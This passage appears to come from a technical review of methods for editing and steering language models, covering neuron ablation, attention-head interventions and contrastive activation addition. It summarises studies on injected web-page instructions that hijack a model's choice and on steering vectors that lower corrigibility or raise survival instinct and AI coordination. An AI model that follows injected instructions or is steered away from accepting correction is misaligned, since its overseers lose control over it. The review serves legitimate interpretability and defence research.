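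The entropy filter can also discard neurons that matter for multilingual text. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that help move a model's internal state between regions associated with particular languages and a region shared across languages. Many of these neurons aren't specific to one language, so a filter that selects for low entropy would miss them.

### Failures to transfer to other tasks

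Adjusting a language's neurons might help a model apply what it learned in English to that language, if those neurons held its competence in the language. To test this, Mondal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of two tasks: XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD, which asks a question about a passage. They then tested the models in other languages while overwriting the target language's neurons with values typical of Wikipedia text in that language.

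In Llama, setting the LAPE neurons to their averages changed XNLI accuracy from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. On XQuAD in Chinese, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10%. A measure that gives credit for partly matching answers fell less, from 77.5 to 62.8, so many of the new answers were probably near misses. Still, nearly the same intervention had made LLaMA-2 answer in the right language.

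Mondal and colleagues used a second selection method that counts how often a neuron's activation exceeds a high percentile of its values, rather than zero. This produced a largely different set of neurons, and setting them to their average activations raised the Chinese score from 56% to 61%. Two reasonable definitions of a "Chinese neuron" led to opposite results on the same test.

Mondal and colleagues also trained the selected neurons along with the attention layers, but this barely changed XNLI scores either. Training randomly chosen neurons instead gave similar results, which suggests that most of the useful learning happened in the attention layers. Their main results for overwriting activations have no such random control.

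They attribute the failures to polysemantic neurons, which carry information about the task as well as the language. That would explain why overwriting them can do so much damage. Another possibility that fits both studies is that neurons near the output control word choice without contributing much to understanding a Hindi sentence. Tang and colleagues measured the language and quality of the generated text, whereas XNLI requires only a label.

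The two groups also disagree about whether zeroing a neuron turns it off. Mondal and colleagues argue that it doesn't, since negative activations can carry information and setting neurons to a low percentile of their activations did more damage. That greater damage appeared with the neurons from their second method. For the LAPE neurons, however, zeroing cut Llama's Hindi XQuAD score from 38% to 23%, while the 10th percentile left it at 37%, so neither value reliably turns off every set of neurons.

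### Hallucination neurons

Researchers have used similar methods to look for neurons behind hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured the length of the vector each neuron added as a fraction of the length of its block's total output, rather than counting how often the neuron fired. This avoids giving weight to neurons that fire often but add almost nothing.

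They then trained a linear classifier to recognise false answers from these contributions. The training used an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the classifier's weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons", which make up less than 0.1% of all neurons in each model.

Gao and colleagues compared detection using the H-neurons with detection using the same number of random neurons. In Mistral-7B, accuracy on trivia questions was 78.4% with the H-neurons and 61.7% with random ones. The H-neurons gave better results in nearly every test, including on biomedical questions that the classifier had not seen in training. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where accuracy was 43.1% with the H-neurons and 50.6% with random ones.

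To test for causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. With larger factors, the models generally accepted more false premises, followed more misleading context, gave up more correct answers when challenged and obeyed more harmful instructions. Compliance rose by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, though it sometimes fell as the factor increased. They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency.

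The scaling experiments have no random-neuron control, so tripling the output of any influential neurons could produce part of the rise. Gao and colleagues also chose how many neurons to keep partly by how well the model answered trivia questions with them suppressed, so good trivia performance after suppression is not independent evidence that the edit is harmless. They acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying these neurons is not enough for effective control.

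In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and added the missing control. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random false answer above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Classifiers using two to nine of the 348,160 neurons scored from 0.61 to 0.97, depending on the model and the questions.

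The causal effect was much smaller. Zeroing nine neurons in Gemma lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, which is more than half of that drop. Cavus and colleagues report a statistically significant effect, but their test compares the edited model with the unedited one, not with the random control. In the medical version, zeroing seven neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points, while zeroing random neurons raised it.

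Suppressing the neurons made the model less accurate, which is also a problem for anyone hoping to reduce hallucinations. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so admitting ignorance more often could not raise the model's score. Cavus and colleagues did not test the model's general abilities after the edit, and they acknowledge that broad damage could explain the result.

The classifiers found a real signal, but the neurons they selected are only some of those that carry it. If two neurons always rise and fall together, an L1 classifier can put all its weight on one of them without losing accuracy, so the choice between them is nearly arbitrary. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier had left out. Refitting with a penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons left at most a quarter of each original set among the top-ranked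 neurons, and no neuron appeared in the selections for all three question sets.

### Large side effects from small edits

The share of neurons that an edit changes is a poor predictor of its side effects. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) traced how Llama-7B completes "The nurse is a" with "woman". Two of the neurons that contributed are in an early layer and respond to the start-of-text marker. Zeroing these two neurons' weights cut reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5% and arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%.

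In Yu and Ananiadou's arithmetic example, the edited model answered "3+5=" with 1 instead of 8. The edit to the early neurons changed the input to an unedited neuron in a later layer, whose output favours the token "eight", and that neuron's value fell from 3.79 to 0.48. Yu and Ananiadou compare the edited model's scores with those of the unedited model, not with the results of random deletions. But Tang and colleagues zeroed far larger random sets of neurons in LLaMA-2 70B with little effect, so deleting two random neurons would be unlikely to do this much harm.

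Counting only positive activations can miss the effect a neuron has when its activation is negative, as the same study illustrates. One of the neurons it links to gender raises words such as "herself" when its activation is positive and words such as "himself" when it is negative. Its activation was 0.15 on the nurse prompt and −0.04 on "The guard is a". Zeroing it removes both effects. Yu and Ananiadou propose selecting neurons by both their direct contribution to the output and the effect of removing them, and report that editing neurons selected this way reduced gender bias in five models while preserving their other abilities.

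Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the neurons whose removal most damages a model. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In Llama-3.3-70B, this took seven neurons, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.4 to 3.9 million. They define "neuron" far more broadly than Tang and colleagues, counting over 1.1 billion in a 72-billion-parameter model, so their fractions are not comparable with LAPE's 1%.

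Their results also show why testing neurons separately can be misleading. They asked a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the capital of France. With one critical neuron zeroed, "Paris" had a probability of 0.74. With two zeroed, the probability was 0.46 and "Paris" was still the top answer, but zeroing the third as well reduced it to 0.000005.

Models differ greatly in how easily removing neurons breaks them. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that zeroing five neurons was enough to make LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, produce nothing but end-of-text tokens. In InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, it took at least 1,200. A neuron edit that proved safe in one model should therefore be tested again before it is used in another.

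### Whether one neuron can stand in for a whole head

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) directly compared neurons with a larger internal object. The researchers gave five Qwen and Gemma models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, then asked for one of the two. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of an attention head's output, whereas the earlier studies used it for feed-forward units.

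They first zeroed each head and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. To exclude heads that matter for every task, they subtracted the average drop on three control tasks, such as asking what "IP" stands for. They then discarded heads that also responded to networking vocabulary without a record. Between one and nine heads remained in each model, out of 128 to 1,152 candidates. A classifier reading these heads' outputs distinguished retrieval prompts from the controls with at least 99.5% accuracy.

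Within those heads, Kadir and colleagues ranked the neurons by the effect of zeroing each one and, separately, by how much information its activation carried about the prompt type. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In that model, the neuron alone matched the full head's AUROC of 1.000. In another, the top neuron by the zeroing test reached only 0.665, while the full head scored 1.000.

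The gap widened on records from an independent source. Without retraining, the classifiers that used whole heads scored at least 0.971, while those that used a single neuron fell below chance in three of the five models. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons in a head carry the same information, so it remains available in the others when one is zeroed. These scores measure detection rather than steering and come from a single run per model.

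## Steering attention heads

At each token position, an attention head computes

output = W_O (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ)

where v₁ to vₙ are the value vectors of the tokens the head can read, a₁ to aₙ are the attention weights it gives them, and W_O is the matrix that converts the result into a vector as long as the residual stream. A researcher can therefore steer a head in two places. Changing the sum in brackets alters what the head sends to the residual stream, and changing the attention weights alters which tokens it reads.

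### Inference-Time Intervention

In the best-known experiment on attention heads' outputs, Li, Patel and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B give fewer false answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs.

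To find the relevant heads, they ran every pair through the model and recorded each head's output, before multiplication by W_O, at the last token. They then trained a separate linear probe for each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, for head 18 in layer 14, correctly classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs.

They kept the K heads with the most accurate probes and changed the sum s in each one to

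s′ = s + ασθ

Here θ is a direction of length 1 that points from false answers towards true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α sets the strength of the shift. Including σ adapts the shift to each head, so with α = 15, a head with σ = 0.2 shifts by 3 and one with σ = 0.05 shifts by 0.75. The model repeats the shift for every token it generates.

After trying different combinations, Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15. The method changes only a few heads, but it shifts each one by 15 standard deviations, which is far outside its usual range.

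The main TruthfulQA score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". The informative share is the combined score divided by the share of true answers. The table also shows results for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | True | Informative (approx.) | Combined score |
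|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 97% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, steered | 49.1% | 89% | 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 99% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca, steered | 66.6% | 98% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 93% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6% | 84% | 74.0% |

The LLaMA rows are not directly comparable with the others because Li and colleagues used 5% of the questions to steer LLaMA but half at a time for Alpaca and Vicuna. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 graded the answers. People who checked the grading for LLaMA found that these graders slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

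Steering made all three models less informative, Vicuna most of all. Raising α makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often, so the combined score rises at first and then falls. Steering also made LLaMA worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.16 to 2.48. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than steering, with a combined score of 49.5%, and doing both raised it only to 51.4%.

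Some of the gain in truthfulness may therefore come from caution. In the same comparison, LLaMA's accuracy barely changed (25.7% to 25.9%) when it had to pick the true answer from a list and couldn't decline to answer. But caution can't explain the gains on three other multiple-choice tests, where Li and colleagues reused the directions and settings from TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects.

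Because the shift is the same for every input, W_O always turns it into the same vector. The changes to all the selected heads in a layer therefore add up to one constant vector, which researchers can store in the model's weights as a bias term. This affects later layers exactly as adding the same vector directly to the residual stream would. Intervening on heads limits which vectors researchers can add, but the shift still applies to every question, including those the model would have answered correctly without it.

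### Choosing a direction within a head

A neuron's activation can only go up or down. Researchers can also zero or scale a head's output without knowing what it represents, but to push it towards true answers they need a direction as well as a head. Li and colleagues compared several directions in LLaMA-7B, choosing the best strength for each:

| Direction added to the selected heads | Strength α | Combined score |
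|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% |
| Learned from pairs of answers without truth labels | 5 | 33.4% |
| The probe's own weights | 15 | 34.8% |
| From the average false answer to the average true one | 20 | 42.3% |

Steering the selected heads in random directions barely raised the score, so the choice of direction matters too. Although probes were used to select the heads, steering along the probes' weights raised the score by only 4.3 points, compared with 11.8 for the difference between averages.

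In an invented example, a head's output has two coordinates, and true answers raise the first by 2 and the second by 1 on average. Among answers of the same kind, the coordinates vary independently and follow normal distributions, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its average difference divided by its variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 4. The probe's direction therefore points almost entirely along the second coordinate, while the difference between averages, (2, 1), points mostly along the first. If later layers respond mainly to the first coordinate, steering along the probe's direction will do little to produce true answers, even though the probe detects them well.

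Li and colleagues also tested whether whole heads were the right unit to select. Selecting whole heads gave the best combined score, 42.3%, compared with 35.4% for shifting every head at the best strength and 39.2% for selecting the same number of coordinates individually from across all the heads. Selecting coordinates produced more true answers than selecting whole heads (55.3% against 45.1%), but the loss on web text was far higher (4.01 against 2.41). The comparison did not include randomly chosen heads, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from ranking heads with probes and how much from changing fewer of them.

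### Attention weights must add up to one

A head applies softmax to its scores, so its attention weights are never negative and always sum to one. Giving one token more weight therefore leaves less for the others.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, had to deal with this when they trained models to report their own attention weights. To check that a report depended on the actual weight, they overwrote the weight with a random number τ between 0 and 1. They then multiplied every other weight by

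(1 − τ) / (1 − a)

where a is the old value of the weight they had changed. This restores the sum to one and keeps the other weights in the same proportions.

Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are the single numbers 6, 0 and 10. The head's output is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.

| Change to the first weight | Weights | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
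| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Raised to 0.8, others unchanged | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| Raised to 0.8, others rescaled | 0.8, 0.12, 0.08 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Set to zero, others unchanged | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Set to zero, others rescaled | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 4 |

Without rescaling, the head has weights that softmax can never produce, but rescaling changes every token's weight. Zeroing the first weight and rescaling the others removes the first token's contribution of 3 but doubles the third token's from 2 to 4, so the output falls by only 1. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the first token contributed little.

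The side effects can be large when one token takes most of the attention weight. Tang, Kim and colleagues note that the start-of-text token can absorb most of a head's attention, and they excluded the half of each layer's heads where this was strongest. If that token has a weight of 0.9, setting it to zero multiplies every other weight by ten.

Researchers can avoid rescaling by hand if they change the scores before softmax. Adding a constant c to one token's score multiplies its weight by eᶜ relative to the others, and softmax then makes the weights sum to one. In the example, adding ln 4, or about 1.39, to the first score gives 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08, the same as the rescaled row. Adding the same constant to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged.

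### Redirecting attention between answers

A language model may answer a question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the prompt argues for it. *HOW LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traced this switch to a few attention heads in Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B.

The experiments used two tasks with four options each. NQ2 has 489 factual questions, each with nine short arguments for a particular wrong answer. These arguments turned between 34% and 63% of the models' correct answers into wrong ones. In the other task, adapted from the Geo-Bench benchmark, the model chooses the best of four web pages for a search query, and one page contains an inserted instruction to pick it.

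To locate the heads, Sun and colleagues ran each model with the persuasive text and patched in one component's output from a run without it. In Llama, patching one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct NQ2 answer by 47.3 percentage points, while patching the next best head raised it by 12.0. They selected one head each in Llama, Gemma and OLMo, and two in Qwen.

These heads appear to copy an answer rather than compute one. Their outputs fall into four clusters, one per option, and the option a head attends to determines the cluster. Sun and colleagues recovered 42.1 of the 47.3 points by patching only the Llama head's attention weights and leaving its value vectors unchanged, so most of the effect of persuasion on this head comes from changing where it attends.

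Attention patterns are weak evidence by themselves, so an experiment was necessary here. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that very different patterns can produce identical predictions, and that removing heavily attended tokens often has little effect.

Sun and colleagues steered the heads by changing their attention scores, which measure how well the current token's query vector matches an earlier token's key vector. They fitted a single direction in the head's input that largely determines which option gets the highest score. They removed this direction's component from all the keys, then added it back at eight standard deviations only to the key of the line break after the option they wanted the model to choose. The edit directly affected only the selected heads' attention from the last token of the prompt.

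Sun and colleagues tested every prompt four times, once with each option as the target. A model that ignored the edit would therefore choose the target in exactly 25% of tests. The switch rate excludes tests where the model had chosen the target before the edit.

| Model | NQ2: target chosen | NQ2: switched to target | Geo-Bench: target chosen | Geo-Bench: switched to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
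| Llama-3 8B | 55.7% | 41.0% | 67.2% | 56.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 75.9% | 67.9% | 61.2% | 48.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 87.7% | 83.7% | 68.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.5% | 86.0% | 71.6% | 62.1% |

Steering along random directions instead switched at most 0.4% of answers. In another control, Sun and colleagues steered the value vector at the same line break while keeping the attention weights fixed. The models then chose the target in exactly 25% of tests and never switched to it.

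This value-only control shows that the edit works by redirecting attention, but it only weakly tests whether changing the information a head sends could also work, because the head multiplies any change to a token's value by the attention weight on that token. If the line break has a weight of 0.05, only a twentieth of the change reaches the head's output. Patching the Llama head's entire output had a slightly larger effect than patching its attention alone.

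The switch rates also come from favourable cases. Sun and colleagues kept only questions where the persuasive text had changed the answer and the model clearly preferred one option both before and after. For Llama on NQ2, this left 277 of 1,179 question-argument pairs, which they split between fitting the direction and testing it. They didn't test free-text answers, where there are no option tokens for a head to copy from.

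They also trained a small correction to the same heads' keys to make the models harder to persuade. On NQ2, accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 points, and the models kept over 95% of the correct answers they gave without persuasion. On Geo-Bench, the models chose the page with the inserted instruction 29 to 47 points less often, but they also changed 18% to 32% of their choices when no page contained one. Applying the same training to random heads in the same layers had almost no effect, so the choice of heads mattered.

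Sun and colleagues traced the routing direction back to earlier heads that read keywords in the persuasive text, so the selected heads are the last part of a small circuit.

### Self-repair and heads that seem unnecessary

Michel and colleagues (2019) zeroed each of the 144 heads in BERT, an early language model, and measured how much its performance dropped. Kadem and Zheng report that the drop was very small for most heads. A small drop may mean that the model doesn't need the head, or that later components compensated for its loss, which is called self-repair.

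Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer. A later head B adds 3 minus whatever A added, but never less than zero, so it normally adds nothing.

| Intervention | A adds | B adds | Logit | ΔF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ablate B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Ablate A, hold B at its original output | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

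Ablating each head separately makes both look useless, although head A normally supplies the entire logit. Only the last two rows show that the answer depends on these heads.

Ablation can also understate a head's importance when another head always does the same job. Kadem and Zheng point out that removing either head may then have little effect, while removing both has a large one. The remaining head's output stays the same after the ablation, whereas in self-repair a later head changes its output in response.

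In their study of introspection, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could make their interventions understate a component's causal role. They suggest freezing the later components that might compensate, as in the last row of the table. Freezing shows what a head contributes in normal operation, while ordinary ablation shows what happens when the head is removed and the rest of the model can react. Someone who wants to delete heads to save computation needs the ablation result, but it applies only to the heads that were removed together. A model that can lose any one of 100 heads may not be able to lose all 100.

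As with neurons, testing every possible group of heads is impractical. Voita and colleagues (2019) avoided this by training an on/off switch for every head at once, with a penalty on the number of heads left on. This selects a set of heads that work together.

Ranking attention heads by their individual effects can badly underestimate their combined effect. In the persuasion study, patching the two Qwen heads one at a time on Geo-Bench raised the probability of the original choice by 13.9 and 10.3 points. Patching both raised it by 47.6 points, nearly twice the sum. The difference isn't necessarily due to self-repair, because probabilities don't rise in proportion to logits.

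### Zeroing heads ranked by a classifier

If ablating heads separately can mislead, another option is to rank them by how well they predict mistakes and remove them in groups. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tried this on three sizes of StarCoder2, a code-writing model, as it filled in missing pieces of Java programs.

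Researchers treated each head's attention weights as an image, with one row and one column per token, and trained a network to compress these images. They then grouped each head's images into clusters of similar patterns. For each type of task, a classifier used the cluster each head fell into to predict whether the model's completion was correct. Its accuracy ranged from 55% to 70% depending on the task, compared with 50% for chance.

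Katzy and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly their patterns pushed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect". They zeroed increasingly large groups of heads from both ends of the ranking, up to 800 heads, and compared the results with zeroing the same number of random heads or heads that had little influence on the classifier. Each test used 1,000 completions the model had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

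Zeroing a few of the top-ranked heads increased the number of correct completions. The largest net gain was 271 out of 2,000, when the 15-billion-parameter model predicted the ends of lines. For text strings, the largest gain was 112, in the 3-billion-parameter model. Zeroing more heads eventually left the models with no correct answers. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened on the string task after zeroing 100 heads from the "incorrect" end of the ranking or 200 from the "correct" end. Zeroing random heads caused a gradual decline, so the number of heads removed doesn't fully explain the collapse.

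The random control supports the claim that the classifier found influential heads. But the classifier didn't identify which heads were causing errors, because removing a few from either end of the ranking could improve accuracy. If heads at the "correct" end were helping the model answer correctly, removing them should have reduced accuracy. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that removing a few heads resolves this competition, but they say this needs more research. The intervention also doesn't match how they chose the heads, since the classifier used information about which tokens a head attends to, while zeroing removes the head's entire output.

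The gain of 271 is also the best result from a search over many group sizes, and it depends on the even split between right and wrong completions. An edit that fixes 35% of a model's wrong completions and spoils 8% of its right ones would produce a net gain of 270 on a set with 1,000 of each. But if the model is normally right 80% of the time, the same edit would fix 7.0% of all completions and spoil 6.4%, raising accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

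## Shifting a trait along a direction in the residual stream

The shift that Li and colleagues applied to attention heads has the same effect on later layers as adding one fixed vector per layer to the residual stream. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a vector to the stream directly. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used it to raise or lower traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers have found that refusal also depends on a direction in the stream.

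### Building the vector

The method starts from questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the trait. For each question, the researcher writes two prompts that differ only in the answer letter at the end, and records the residual stream at that letter in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

N is the number of questions, hᵢ⁺ is the activation when question i ends with the answer that shows the trait, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation when it ends with the opposite answer. The vector v therefore equals the mean of the hᵢ⁺ activations minus the mean of the hᵢ⁻ activations. The researcher then adds αv to the residual stream at the same layer, at every token after the user's prompt. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should weaken it.

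Averaging over many questions removes differences that have nothing to do with the trait. In this invented example, the first coordinate tracks the trait and the second tracks the letter:

| Question | Answer with the trait | Opposite answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: (3, 2) | B: (1, −2) | (2, 4) |
| 2 | B: (4, −1) | A: (2, 3) | (2, −4) |

The average difference is (2, 0). Question 1 alone would give (2, 4), which mostly pushes the model towards the letter A. With α = 1.5, the method adds (3, 0), so an activation of (6, 8) becomes (9, 8).

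The effects of the answer letters cancel only if the trait is paired with A about as often as with B. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separated by letter, but by trait only from about a third of the way through the model.

In Llama 2 13B, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction or changes from people) raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector worked less well. Subtracting it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, changed little. Larger multipliers made free-text answers worse, so Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range they used.

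### How much capability a stronger trait costs

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, replaced that informal restriction with an explicit limit on lost capability. The experiment used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. It covered the same seven behaviours as Panickssery and colleagues: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

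A multiplier of 1 means little by itself, because the lengths of both the steering vectors and the residual stream vary between layers and models. Raj rescaled the seven vectors in each layer to their average length m and measured strength as

η = |α| m / r

where r is the average length of the unsteered stream at that layer. In the example above, the vector has length 2 and α is 1.5. If the stream's average length is 10, then η = 0.3, which means the push is 30% as long as a typical activation.

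To choose a layer, Raj tested every layer with multipliers of −1 and 1, then tested nine layers around the best one with multipliers from −2 to 2. Raj selected the layer with the largest combined effect in the two directions. Layer numbers start from 0, and depth runs from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

| Model | Number of layers | Selected layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
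| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

The best layers were close together within each model, but Qwen's were much deeper than those in the other models, so a layer that works in one model may be a poor choice in another.

Raj then looked for the multiplier that shifted the behaviour most without lowering the model's score on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) or HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases per limit. Raj checked both behaviour and capabilities on new questions without changing the chosen settings.

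| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable multiplier | Passed both checks on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

Across the 109 distinct settings, steering moved the probability of the matching answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. With a 1-point limit on capability, 23 of the 24 settings still shifted the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

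The check was strict because it required the lower end of a confidence interval for the change in accuracy to stay within the limit. Suppose steering changed the result on 6% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy would stay the same, but the lower end of the interval would be more than 1 point below zero. Raj acknowledges that some failures at the 1-point limit may reflect this uncertainty rather than real damage.

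Raj also compared each vector with random directions of the same length, vectors built from the same questions with shuffled labels, and random directions scaled to disturb unrelated outputs as much as the vector did. All three had average effects close to zero, so the behavioural shifts depend on the learned direction rather than on a general disturbance.

The three protected tests did not detect some of the damage. With settings chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The accuracy drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases because Raj used just 64 mathematics problems. Both kinds of damage tended to grow with η (rank correlation 0.57 for mathematics and 0.82 for text prediction). GSM8K may be more sensitive because the model must write out a solution,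 and the vector changes the stream again at each new token.

Vectors that shifted multiple-choice answers didn't always shift free text in the intended direction. A language model graded answers to 24 open-ended questions per behaviour from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more of the behaviour. The average sycophancy score was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with it added. The average hallucination score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 in both steered conditions, so subtracting the vector did not reduce hallucination. Raj did not check the grades against human judgements.

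Other work also finds that steering works much better for some behaviours than for others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did, but scored 40 to 60 points below prompting for specific identities such as Marie Curie and professions such as doctor. Steering along a direction may work better for a broad tendency than for a role that combines knowledge, manner and a life story.

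Steering one behaviour can also change others. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours with η = 0.2 and measured the other six. The cosine similarity of two vectors, which is their overlap after scaling both to length 1, correlated only weakly with the side effect (0.29). The absolute values of the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Even when a push changes the reading along another direction, the effect on behaviour depends on how later layers use that reading.

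### Which activations to use

Researchers can't list every direction, so the contrasting examples determine which one the method finds. How those examples are designed can matter as much as the steering itself. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering method fixed and varied only the text and token positions from which it took the activations.

They tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on targets such as mentioning coffee, using many emoji, refusing, or giving readable nonsense. They built the vectors in several ways, including averages, differences and SAE features. A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable. The table gives average success rates:

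| Text used to build the vector | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and an answer showing the behaviour | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Ye and colleagues argue that steering works best with activations taken when the model is about to produce a behaviour. The best source was a prompt that did not itself contain the behaviour. At the last token of a prompt that asks for emoji, for example, the model is about to write some, whereas the tokens of a finished answer partly record what it has already written.

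Styles make this hard to test, because a model that has already used emojis in an answer is usually about to add more. Ye and colleagues therefore used 16 tasks that are finished once the model gives the answer, such as giving the opposite of "big". Vectors taken from the token just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that already included the answer.

Ye and colleagues also removed irrelevant information from these activations. One of their prompts includes a request to talk about dogs, examples, and a final question followed by an unfinished sentence, "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at the last word reflects both the request and the sentence itself. They ran the question and unfinished sentence without the request or examples, and subtracted that activation from the original. Vectors made by averaging these differences succeeded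 86.3% of the time in Gemma, compared with 60.1% for ordinary contrasts between positive and negative examples. Success rose from 34.8% to 54.6% in Llama and from 58.4% to 72.5% in Qwen.

These figures are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, so settings fixed in advance would probably do worse. The ranking of the sources seems more reliable, because when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, activations from the last token of the prompt still worked better than activations averaged over answers. They class CAA with the methods that use both prompt and answer, but their answers were written-out responses rather than single letters, so the comparison doesn't directly test CAA's format.

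### One layer or several

The effect of steering at one layer may not last to the end of the model. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate how happy, sad or frightening they were. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the residual stream, then tried to change the ratings by adding the probes' weight vectors to the stream.

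Adding a probe's vector at a single layer had no effect on the ratings. Probes detected the change at the steered layer, but it disappeared a few layers later. When Bigelow and colleagues steered about seven adjacent layers at once, the effect lasted to the output. The problem occurred only with vectors from probes; vectors from differences between averages, as in CAA, worked at a single layer.

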